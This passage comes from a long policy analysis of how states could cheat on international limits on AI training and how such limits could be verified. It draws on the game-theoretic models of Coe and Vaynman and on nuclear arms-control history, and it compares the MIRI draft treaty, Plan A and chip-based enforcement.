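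A cheater can prepare for all this by moving its chips underground, splitting them among several sites or keeping them off the internet. Gan cites Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who observe that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. If an agreement relied on sabotage, the sabotage would therefore have to work against the defences a country could build during the pause as well as the ones it has now.

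The threats are most credible when carrying them out would do the least damage. A threat to restart is believable if the resulting race would not be too dangerous, sanctions if they cost little to maintain, and sabotage if it stays secret and small. A government facing a nuclear-armed cheater would probably combine these responses, starting with measures it could reverse if the evidence turned out to be wrong.

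### Can anyone take back a copied model?

None of these responses can guarantee that a finished model is destroyed. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. Once training ends, the cheater can keep the model without hiding a building full of chips, and a drive in a safe is as hard to find as Schelling's plutonium in a refrigerator.

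Inspectors could watch the cheater delete every copy they knew about, but they could not show that it had no others. Copying a file uses up no material, so inspectors could not check a model against production records as they checked South Africa's uranium. The engineers would also remember how they had trained the model.

The hidden file is useful only if the cheater can run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the trillion-weight model would need at least 25 chips. Satellites could not find an installation that small. Running thousands of copies as researchers or hackers would take tens of thousands of chips, and inspectors would have a much better chance of finding those. Taking away the cheater's large stocks of chips would therefore limit what it could do with a copied model.

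Honest countries could also reduce the value of a violator's AI system by matching its capabilities or by repairing the software flaws it was likely to exploit. Both take time, and the system does not become outdated while the honest countries remain paused.

The best time to respond is therefore before training finishes. The project is easiest to find then, because it still needs all its chips running, and stopping it leaves the cheater with only an unfinished model. A cheater can shorten training by using more chips. With more than five times as many chips, Parshall's two-year project could finish in four and a half months. The faster project would be much easier to detect, but inspectors and governments would have only that long to find it, agree on what they had found and stop it.

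## Would inspection reveal more than a state can afford?

Inspectors with only a few months to find a secret training run would want to enter many data centres at short notice. A government might keep them out even if it were not cheating, because the same buildings hold other secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

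They accept that governments fear cheating, but point out that a government can ease a rival's fear. Although it cannot easily prove that its intentions are peaceful, it can open its factories and bases so that the rival can see what it is building. If enough access would remove that fear, fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why agreements fail. Governments must also have some reason to refuse access.

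### Could monitoring overcome any temptation?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, states A and B divide something in dispute, such as territory. B could arm itself and demand a larger share. A could respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming too, all of which are costly. Under an agreement, B does not arm and A gives it a better share than it would otherwise get. If A catches B cheating, both go back to what they would have done without an agreement. B has no reason to cheat in secret if

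δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The symbols have these meanings:

- k is what B pays to try to arm for one period, say a month.
- λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that month.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not succeeded.
- W is what B can expect from then on if it succeeds, and V is what it can expect with no agreement.
- S is the total value that the agreement saves by avoiding arming and conflict.
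- δ is a number slightly below 1, because states value next month a little less than this one.

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. The left side is the most B can lose by cheating, which is S multiplied by the chance that the attempt ends the agreement. An attempt ends the agreement if it succeeds, since everyone then knows B is armed, or if it fails and A detects it.

The table uses invented numbers. Everything in dispute is worth 1 a month forever, or 100 in total when δ is 0.99. Without an agreement the states would fight, and A would expect to get 50 and B 30, so S is 20. Each attempt to arm costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of success.

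| What B could gain by cheating | W − V | Detection needed each month |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weapons above a limit of a hundred | 40 | 5.5% |
| The only weapons under a ban | 50 | 11% |
| Everything in dispute | 70 | 22% |

The first two rows show why Coe and Vaynman think a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred. But even when B could win everything, A needs only a 22 percent chance of detecting cheating each month.

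Their most surprising result is that the two states can always reach an agreement if inspection doesn't weaken either state's security, however great the temptation to cheat. Suppose A could see everything B did. If B began to arm, A would know at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. Signing would leave A no worse off militarily, and while B complied, both would avoid the expense of arming and the damage of conflict.

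The argument depends on A reacting before B gets far. In the last row of the table, even certain detection of failed attempts would not deter B if an attempt had more than about a 30 percent chance of succeeding within the month. The argument also depends on A being able to respond as well after signing as before. A state that promises not to build something new can do that, but a nuclear power that had dismantled its arsenal would have to rebuild it first. B also starts unarmed in the model, so inspectors only have to notice new work, whereas Schelling's cheater keeps old plutonium in a well. The result is weakest for the complete nuclear ban that Schelling and Waltz had in mind. It fits an AI pause better, because both countries would keep the models and chips they already had.

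### How inspection can rule out an agreement

Inspectors looking for one weapon may also learn how many other weapons a base holds, or how to attack it. If they learn enough, their government may prefer to use the information in a war or an arms race. Both states will keep the agreement only if

1 + δW_A − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W_A is what A would expect to get from a conflict, given what its inspectors had learned. The terms containing k, W and V are what B would expect to get if it expelled the inspectors and armed openly. The 1 is the value of the current month, and the right side is the value of everything in dispute. If the left side is larger, no division of the total can satisfy both states.

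In the example of a ban, W_A is 50 without inspections and can be at most 66 for an agreement to be possible. If even the least intrusive inspections that would deter B raised it to 70, there could be no agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In the online appendix to their *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, both states can arm and inspect each other, and a trade-off too severe for either one rules out an agreement.

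The trade-off depends on where inspectors have to look and what else is there. To check a ban on producing fissile material, they would visit a few large plants. To check a ban on making that material into weapons, they might have to search many military bases, because a state could pass off the work as tests of conventional explosives.

### Iraq, warships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, explain that inspections endangered Saddam Hussein personally. The Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but inspectors who toured them would learn about his security. The United States was trying to help his opponents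 overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq could have proved its innocence and avoided the war. This assumes that the United States would have left Saddam in power once it was satisfied about Iraq's weapons, which he had good reason to doubt. Fear of cheating also had some basis, since Iraq planned to restart its programmes after sanctions ended.

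Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them without inspections. Air forces were much harder to limit because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft. The Allies had shown in Germany after 1918 that intrusive supervision could work, but Britain would not accept it at home. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", and France would then have seen how little it could rely on Britain's promise to defend it.

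In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspectors on the ground. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they could not accept such inspections either, partly because inspectors might learn warhead designs. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, which relied on satellites instead of inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement. Satellites could count launchers, such as silos and submarines, but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers.

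Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add a second reason in *Dual Use Deception*. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. A decade later, the missiles stood in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could easily tell them apart.

The INF talks succeeded only after the trade-off between verification and secrecy came to look mild. It had looked severe in the first round, which ran from 1980 to 1983 and failed. In that round, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have visited a Kellogg's cereal factory. They could also have visited plants that used secret stealth and radar technology, and the CIA advised doing without inspections altogether.

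In the second round, American engineers designed a narrower check. One Soviet factory made the permitted SS-25 missile, which had the same first stage as the banned SS-20. An X-ray device at the factory gate could measure the second stage, where the two differed, without anyone opening the container. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes another instrument, which distinguished the two missiles by their neutron emissions. Soviet officials still complained later that the X-ray images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

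Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, General Akhromeev warned that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him. They had come to think that inspections would embarrass the military more than weaken the country. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, but Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West. That gave him a reason to decide that inspections were harmless, so his political aims may have changed both the assessment of the danger and the outcome.

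A neutral inspectorate could in principle see everything and tell the other side only whether a state was complying. But the UN inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be independent, and the CIA used them to gather intelligence. An inspectorate for AI agreements would need to convince a suspicious host that this could not happen again.

### Are data centres harder to inspect than reactors?

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies, asking how easily others can tell each one's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely armed forces and industry use it. A technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart needs closer inspection. If it is also widely used, inspectors will see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

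| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since the 1970s: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group a "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons moved into this group as space technology spread. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. Inspectors might have settled such disputes, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites. Three rounds of talks failed. The only agreement in the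 group, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectors.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But inspectors in a power station learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. They mentioned no military risk beyond the nuclear programme, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

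Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and think attempts to control it will face insurmountable problems. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses their framework to reach a similar conclusion about AI in general. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) adds that the difficulty of telling military from civilian AI varies during a model's development, and that AI's spread through the economy matters most once the model is in use.

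The evidence for this pessimism is weaker than it appears. Vaynman and Volpe left microprocessors and other components out of their study, and only five of their technologies are in the dead zone. They also mainly consider agreements that would ban military AI and permit civilian AI. A cap on training compute would cover both, so inspectors would only have to distinguish training runs above the cap from other uses of the chips, which is a much narrower problem, though still technically difficult.

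A cap does not solve the problem that data centres have many uses. The same one may be used to train a commercial model, answer customers' questions and analyse intelligence in a single week. Baker describes nuclear agreements that made inspection easier by requiring states to make certain weapons look different or to limit the number of sites. States could similarly keep secret military work out of the data centres that inspectors visit. But the data centres closed to inspectors would then be an obvious place to train a forbidden model.

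Inspecting AI also carries a risk of theft that watching missiles leave a factory does not, because someone who gets into a data centre's network might copy a model that cost billions of dollars to develop. Restricting how much information leaves the building would prevent this. If an inspector's device could send out only one kilobyte a day, it would need over five million years to leak a two-terabyte model.

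Training methods are harder to protect. A description of a better method might be ten kilobytes, which the same device could leak in ten days. In Gan's model, most of the follower's early progress comes from learning from the leader. Inspections that leaked methods would speed up that learning and leave the leader less time to respond to a violation.

### Better monitoring can mean better spying

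In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, examines how this might work between the United States and China. In his example, both countries can continue training, but they must declare any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. The agreement only gives each country warning of what the other is doing, and Daley thinks they might want this if neither expected a short lead to become permanent. A country that did expect a permanent lead would have little reason to join.

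AI companies and data centre operators would keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A technical secretariat run by both countries would compare selected records with lists of chips, and could ask to visit a site if they did not match. To judge whether a run was above the threshold, the secretariat might need to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected and how busy they were. From this information, it could also learn how quickly the country could assemble computing power for an emergency, which sites did national security work, and how a leading company organised its training.

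Summaries can reveal more than a government or company intends. Even if reports covered only whether each run was legal, they would show how often a company started one. Records of broken chips would show how reliable a country's computing was. An AI system could combine these with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements to work out when the next model was due. The other side can also keep the records and analyse them years later with better AI, so a government has to consider what future systems might discover.

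Daley describes how the fear of spying could reinforce itself. A government afraid of spying releases less information, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival then asks for more access, which increases the fear. Better analysis helps inspectors find violations, but it also makes each piece of data more revealing, so it could make an agreement harder to reach. In Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis raises both τ and W_A.

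Daley does not measure which of the two rises faster. That would depend partly on what rivals already know. A foreign intelligence service that has photographed a data centre and estimated its power supply gains little from an official report of the same facts, but could gain a lot from a detailed log of a training run.

Inspection would expose different things on each side. When the CIA considered a census of Soviet and American forces in 1951, it expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily from inspecting atomic research, while the United States would learn more about general conditions in a closed society. Coe and Vaynman treat the CIA's effort to compare these "collateral" gains as a sign that it took the problem seriously. Similarly, the country with the better AI would have more technical secrets to lose, while the more secretive country would risk more from any visit.

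Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is that the inspection equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, so that the inspected country doesn't have to rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they don't need. That country should also be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of unneeded information in six limited tasks, but Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

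### What could a country prove without giving away its secrets?

A company can publish a commitment to a model, which is a short string of characters computed from the model's weights. Nobody can recover the weights from the string, and if the company substitutes another model, the string will no longer match. The company can then use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

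*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof of this kind for language models. An auditor knows the model's general design and the texts in a test. The company states a score and proves that the committed weights achieve it, while keeping the weights hidden. This would help with an agreement that limited test scores, but it would not show how much compute the training used.

Other proofs cover the training itself. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a company can prove that it carried out each step correctly on the committed data, then combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies this approach to small adjustments to an existing model. Its method hides the training data and reveals little more than whether the company kept to the agreed rules and budgets.

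These methods are not ready for the largest training runs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes proofs of training as prototypes and substantially harder than proofs that a finished model gave a certain answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the researcher Yonadav Shavit, who considers zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient at this scale. He suggests the two sides check samples of the work on a neutral group of computers that both trust.

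Even a zero-knowledge system reveals something. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving that an AI company's answers come from the model it promised, lists what outsiders can still learn: when the company updates its model, when the service is down, and how long the model's hidden reasoning is for each request. Daley warned about this kind of information. Listing it at least lets a government decide in advance whether it can accept the leak.

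Special chips could do the accounting more cheaply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one proposal in which each AI chip shares a tamper-proof case with a second processor that records how much computing the chip does. The records could also rule out secret work by accounting for all of a chip's working time. However, each country would suspect the other of building a back door into the second processor.

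*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid this problem with a gateway that would copy the traffic on a data centre's cables and store a short fingerprint of it, without requiring any chip that both sides trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) sets out a similar system that operators could add to existing data centres. Inspectors would later choose fingerprints at random, and the host would have to repeat the matching work in a sealed room that only the verdict would leave.

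If inspectors check n random pieces of work and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that violations make up less than about 3/n of the total. Three hundred clean checks lower this limit to about 1 percent. But in a data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of top speed, 1 percent is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations a year. Ten thousand clean checks would lower the limit to about 4 × 10^23 operations a year.

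Random checks are easiest for a finished model, which produces separate answers that the host can reproduce one at a time. Training is harder to check because thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so repeating part of a run could occupy much of the data centre. The host would also have to reproduce the original calculation exactly.

Power meters reveal much less about the work, but they also give inspectors weaker evidence. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) reports measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips showing that an inspector who knows only the power use and the declared number format can set just a loose limit on hidden computing. Further checks can tighten the limit, but some require the host to disclose more.

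Few of these ideas have faced a realistic test. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using the protected areas on some chips to test AI models confidentially. All three organisations wanted the pilot to succeed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* (2026) predicts that basic versions of confidential testing will be available soon, though perhaps not ones that could withstand attacks by a well-funded state.

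All these methods apply only to data centres that inspectors know about. Searching for undeclared sites creates its own trade-off, because the buildings inspectors want to enter may be ordinary businesses or military bases with no AI in them.

### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have visited some of the doubtful sites, but the Soviet Union thought they might also spy. The two sides had other differences, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal. Both proposed quotas were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert.

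The difference between three and seven visits could still have mattered. If five of 50 doubtful events in a year were secret tests, inspectors choosing sites at random would have had a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test with three visits, and a 55 percent chance with seven. A government that thought a 32 percent chance was enough to deter cheating, as in Gan's example, would have accepted seven visits but not three. A government that wanted 63 percent would have accepted neither. Scientists' estimates of the chance of detection could not settle how high that chance needed to be.

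Doubts about verification can also serve political ends. Scientists had found that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley, drawing on the work of arms control historian Nancy Gallagher, describes how opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe to allow on its own territory, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame.

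Negotiators limiting AI would face similar disputes over how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. Opponents could always describe a smaller or better disguised run that inspectors might miss. Some of these objections would be right, especially as training methods improved, and governments would need a way to tell the valid ones from excuses.

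Panda and McKeon think politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification, though technology has limited it too. They advise people working on AI to avoid worst-case thinking when deciding what verification must achieve. Demanding near certainty means many more inspection visits. If each visit has the same small chance of detecting a violation, raising the overall chance of detection from 63 to 95 percent takes three times as many visits, and reaching 99 percent takes more than four and a half times as many. Each extra visit also gives inspectors another opportunity to learn something unrelated to the agreement.

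This advice is easiest to follow when a missed violation would do limited harm. A government that loses a few months' lead can recover, so it can tolerate a fair chance of missing one. If it believes that a secret AI project could give a rival a permanent advantage, even a 10 percent chance of being deceived may be too much. The same belief makes the rival's secrets more valuable and intrusive inspection more dangerous. Governments that expect AI to be decisive may therefore want the most verification of their rivals and be least willing to accept inspection themselves.

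Joint experiments could narrow the disagreement before negotiators settle on their numbers. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted some of its ideas. Daley proposes similar work on AI, in which specialists from both sides would test what a monitoring system can detect, what information it leaks and how soon it gives warning. He thinks this work would have to move much faster than the nuclear group's did, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

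## Which kinds of AI agreement would be least tempting to break?

Inspectors have to look for whatever an agreement forbids, and the most detailed proposals for AI forbid very different things. One would keep training far below its present scale. Another would let AI improve at a pace the parties agree on. Some engineers would rather build the rules into the chips.

### A ban on large training runs

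MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban building or using superintelligent AI. It would also limit ordinary training to keep anyone from getting close to it. The table gives the limits in the version MIRI summarised in May 2026. The last column shows how long 16 H100s running at 40 percent of top speed would take to reach each limit.

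| Operations in a run | Rule | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 | Developer reports the run, and inspectors approve and monitor it | 18 days |
| Above 10^23 | No further training of an existing model | 6 months |
| Above 10^24 | No training at all, with a few exceptions | 5 years |

No one could keep more than sixteen H100s, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, outside the system. Owners of larger clusters would have to move them to sites monitored by a joint inspectorate, which would also track new chips from the factory. Both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each monitored run.

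By 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, ten times the draft's highest limit. The draft is a zero agreement about superintelligence, but it works more like a cap on other AI because the parties could keep using safe existing models. Its drafters call the limits guesses, and the limits would have to fall as training became more efficient. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, a run of 10^24 operations about two and a half years from now would achieve what takes 10^26 today. The inspectorate could therefore lower the limits. The draft also restricts research on more efficient training, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips.

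These research limits are probably the most tempting part to break. A small team can work out a better training method with pen and paper and test it on 16 legal chips. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on whistle-blowers, national intelligence and the suspected country's own regulators. If researchers everywhere else had obeyed the limits, the cheater would have the method to itself, much like a state with the only hidden bombs. But the cheater would still need many more chips to use the method fully, which would give inspectors another chance to catch it.

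A state accused of cheating would have five days to answer. The council that rules on violations would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and it decides by consensus, so it seems unlikely to find against either. But the draft also lets each state respond to credible evidence of cheating with sanctions, asset freezes and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities concerned. O'Hanlon's rules for a world without nuclear weapons would let an honest state rearm if another cheated. MIRI's draft concentrates instead on stopping the cheater, because MIRI expects a race to superintelligence to end in catastrophe for everyone.

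A state may leave the agreement on 12 months' notice, and during that time the others can make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. A government that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would therefore have little reason to give notice.

### A ceiling that rises for everyone

Plan A, which Gan used as a test case, comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Published in July 2026, it is a story about how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, both countries move nearly all their AI chips to data centres that the other can audit. They set a ceiling on capability and raise it together in the early 2030s, then pause when AI is about as capable as the best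 human experts. They use those AIs to work on safety, and continue when they are confident that they can control something stronger.

The AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. If they missed 1.5 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, a cheater could have the equivalent of 300,000 H100s. Working together efficiently, these chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about ten days.

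The value of such a run depends on what AI everyone else has. Under MIRI's draft, honest states would still be using models from before the agreement, so a cheater with 300,000 hidden chips might soon have the best AI in the world. Under Plan A, honest states would keep improving their AI, with more than sixty times as many chips as the cheater. The AI Futures Project estimates that the hidden project would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That may be optimistic, since Koopmanschap and Barten expected about 5 percent of the world's chips to remain unaccounted for, but cheating would still gain less under Plan A than under MIRI's draft.

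Each government would regulate its own companies and check the other's. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost several billion dollars and that it would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Companies would also have to publish how they train their models. Publication eases the transparency–security trade-off, because inspectors cannot steal a method that is already public. But it also gives every hidden project the latest methods, so Plan A is designed to get most of its progress from additional chips and to slow the search for better methods.

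Under one kind of agreement, if one side cheats, the other destroys its new chips. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a way to do this without attacking either country's territory. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where each could destroy the other's. Each country could also hold switches that turn off the other's chips.

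Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that a government probably wouldn't carry out this threat. Suppose China discovers that the United States is cheating. If China destroys the American data centres, it expects to lose its own in return, and the United States may already have copied its improved model to a safe place. China would also end up further behind in chips. By 2040 in the scenario, it has more than half as many chips as the United States, but only a tenth as many of the older chips that both countries keep in storage, beyond the reach of the threat.

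*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that Plan A has no procedure for deciding what is allowed. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi gives way. One of Plan A's authors replied that even this would be better than having no agreement. That may be right, but vague rules help cheaters, who can say that a new method was never forbidden. They also make it harder for a government to justify destroying a rival's data centres. Experts might argue for weeks about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can show that missiles are in the air.

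### Chips that enforce the rules

In *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider two kinds of agreement that could use AI chips with built-in tamper-proof recorders. In one, the chips only provide proof of the work they have done, and governments respond to violations themselves. In the other, the chips block forbidden work. They might, for example, stop a training run at a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests.

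All the governments in charge would have to sign any change to the chips' rules. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip without a valid version would lock. A country could leave the agreement only by building ordinary chips, which would take long enough for others to notice.

Inspectors would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they examined one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered chips. If the batch were 20,000, enough for a large secret project, they would be almost certain to pick one. They would still have to recognise what was wrong with it.

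Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two rivals would keep such an agreement. Cooperation is worth 1 to each side, and winning an AI race is worth V. Losing the race is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe, which happens with probability d if they race. A state that cheats first wins with probability w. It does better by complying if

V(1 − d)w < 1

If V is 1.5 and d is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as the first cheater's chance of winning is below 74 percent. If V is 2, the limit falls to 56 percent. Both limits assume that defeat is no better than catastrophe, which makes the agreement look more stable. If losing were worth 0.5, the limit in the first example would fall to 61 percent.

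Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable with chips that only report than with chips that refuse forbidden work. If a state stops reporting, its rival can restart its own development immediately, so w stays near 50 percent. But if a state secretly unlocks chips that refuse forbidden work, its rival's chips stay locked until the rival finds a way to unlock them too. The cheater might also refuse to sign the next update, leaving the rival with chips that no longer work. One state then escapes a rule that still binds everyone else, which is the worst feature of a nuclear ban.

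Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a world in which breaking the rules for a few hours could bring a decisive advantage. Locks might then be worth the risk, because a government that received an alarm would have no time to act on it. They did not find this scenario plausible in 2025, but it could become plausible if the world's stock of chips grew as much as forecast in Plan A.

### Is a cap on AI safer than a ban?

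A nuclear cap is safer than a ban because each side keeps enough weapons to retaliate against a cheater. Plan A has a similar advantage over a freeze when the cheating is secret, because a hidden project has to compete with legal AI that keeps getting better. The greater danger is that a government could expel the auditors and use all its legal data centres to build superintelligence as fast as it can.

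In Forethought's reading of Plan A, computing power grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the parties hold back better methods. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would go about five times as fast with ten times the computing power. The table applies these figures to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030, and to a hidden stock of chips that does not grow.

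| | 2030 | 2033 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power, relative to 2030 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Hidden chips' share of the total | 1.5% | 0.015% | 0.00015% |
| Time for an intelligence explosion | 12 months | 15 days | 15 hours |

The same growth that makes a hidden project harmless leaves less time to respond to an open breakout. Gan likewise found that a growing stock of chips limits how long a pause can hold. If governments needed ten days to confirm a violation and act on it, they would have ample time in 2030 and almost none in 2033, and by 2040 they would be far too late. A state that feared a rival might break out would have a reason to do so first.

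New START's limit on empty launchers dealt with a milder version of this problem. The equivalent for AI would be to limit the number of chips as well as what they may train. Forethought suggests limiting chips first, by stopping construction of new data centres and chip factories while letting AI improve slowly through better methods. One participant in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* guesses that heavy restrictions on chips alone could gain 15 to 30 years, even if research on methods continued.

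However, better methods can leak, and a hidden project with a fixed number of chips then keeps getting stronger. The safer design therefore depends on which kind of cheating is harder to stop. Freezing the hardware is better if inspectors can find nearly all hidden chips but governments are slow to act. Adding chips is better if many chips are unaccounted for but governments could stop an open breakout within days. Forethought would start with the freeze because governments can build more data centres later but would be very reluctant to tear down existing ones.

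A ban alone does not prevent breakout. MIRI's draft would gather existing chips at monitored sites without destroying them, so a state could still expel the inspectors and begin training. It would start more slowly than under Plan A if the parties had also limited chip production and research. But its rivals' AI would be no better than when they signed the agreement.

The comparison also depends on how well the AI permitted by an agreement can protect its owner. A well-protected nuclear arsenal can deter a much larger one, but nobody knows whether there is a level of AI capability that would be enough in the same way. If permitted AI can repair most of the software flaws that slightly better AI would exploit, a cap protects states that comply. If the better AI always wins, permitted AI offers little protection, and a government should care mainly about how far ahead a cheater could get before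 anyone stopped it.

### Why the leader and the follower want different terms

Aarne and Petrie's inequality also shows who would sign an agreement. Suppose winning a race is worth 1.5 times as much as an equal agreement, and the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning. The leader would prefer an equal agreement only if it thought a race had more than a 17 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If it thought the chance was 10 percent, it would want terms about 8 percent better than equal ones. The follower, with a 20 percent chance of winning, would sign even if a race were safe. If each side believed it had an 80 percent chance of winning, neither would accept an equal agreement at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe.

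Leaders and followers would also ask for different promises. A leader would like to keep its lead and promise not to use it against others, for example by not developing defences that would make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. A follower has reason to distrust this promise, because when AI produces a weapon that nobody thought to forbid, the follower will be much weaker and have less to bargain with. It would rather secure equal limits, shared access to the best models or a veto over new training runs, and do so early.

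Plan A gives the follower a good deal, and predicts that China would agree to it because an enforced tie is better than losing. Those terms worry Forethought because, if the agreement collapsed, China would have caught up in methods and come much closer in chips. Forethought would prefer a version that preserved more of the present balance.

China, however, may not think it is losing. The LessWrong essay puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. China might therefore see no need for one of the most intrusive agreements in history. A Plan A co-author replied that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. Both sides are most likely to want a deal at the same time if neither is sure who would win.

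A threat to destroy data centres is also unequal if one economy relies on them more. The same essay describes a hypothetical Chinese government that decides it could do without AI more easily than the United States could. That government might then invent a violation as a pretext for destroying both countries' chips.

### Companies and other countries

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A assumes each country has the other's strengths. The United States has independent experts and strong courts, but cannot quickly direct its companies. China can direct its companies more easily, but its system is badly suited to outside audits and to disclosing military-linked work. Each government would therefore find it hardest to deliver what the other most wanted. An American president might sign in good faith and then lose in court or in Congress,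 which could look the same as cheating to Beijing.

Other countries would gain influence over time. In Plan A they accept the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. By 2040 they have 45 percent of the world's computing power, more than either the United States or China. Forethought points out that if Europe reached the frontier, some of its data centres would have to be within China's reach and others within America's. The United States would then depend on China to help stop a European breakout, and could do little if China and Europe cheated together.

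Chips that enforce rules have a similar problem. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto over changes to the rules. Each additional veto protects a country from abuse but also makes the rules harder to tighten when a new danger appears, since the government least worried about it can block the change. Aarne and Petrie suggest smaller states could share one signature.

### What governments have agreed so far

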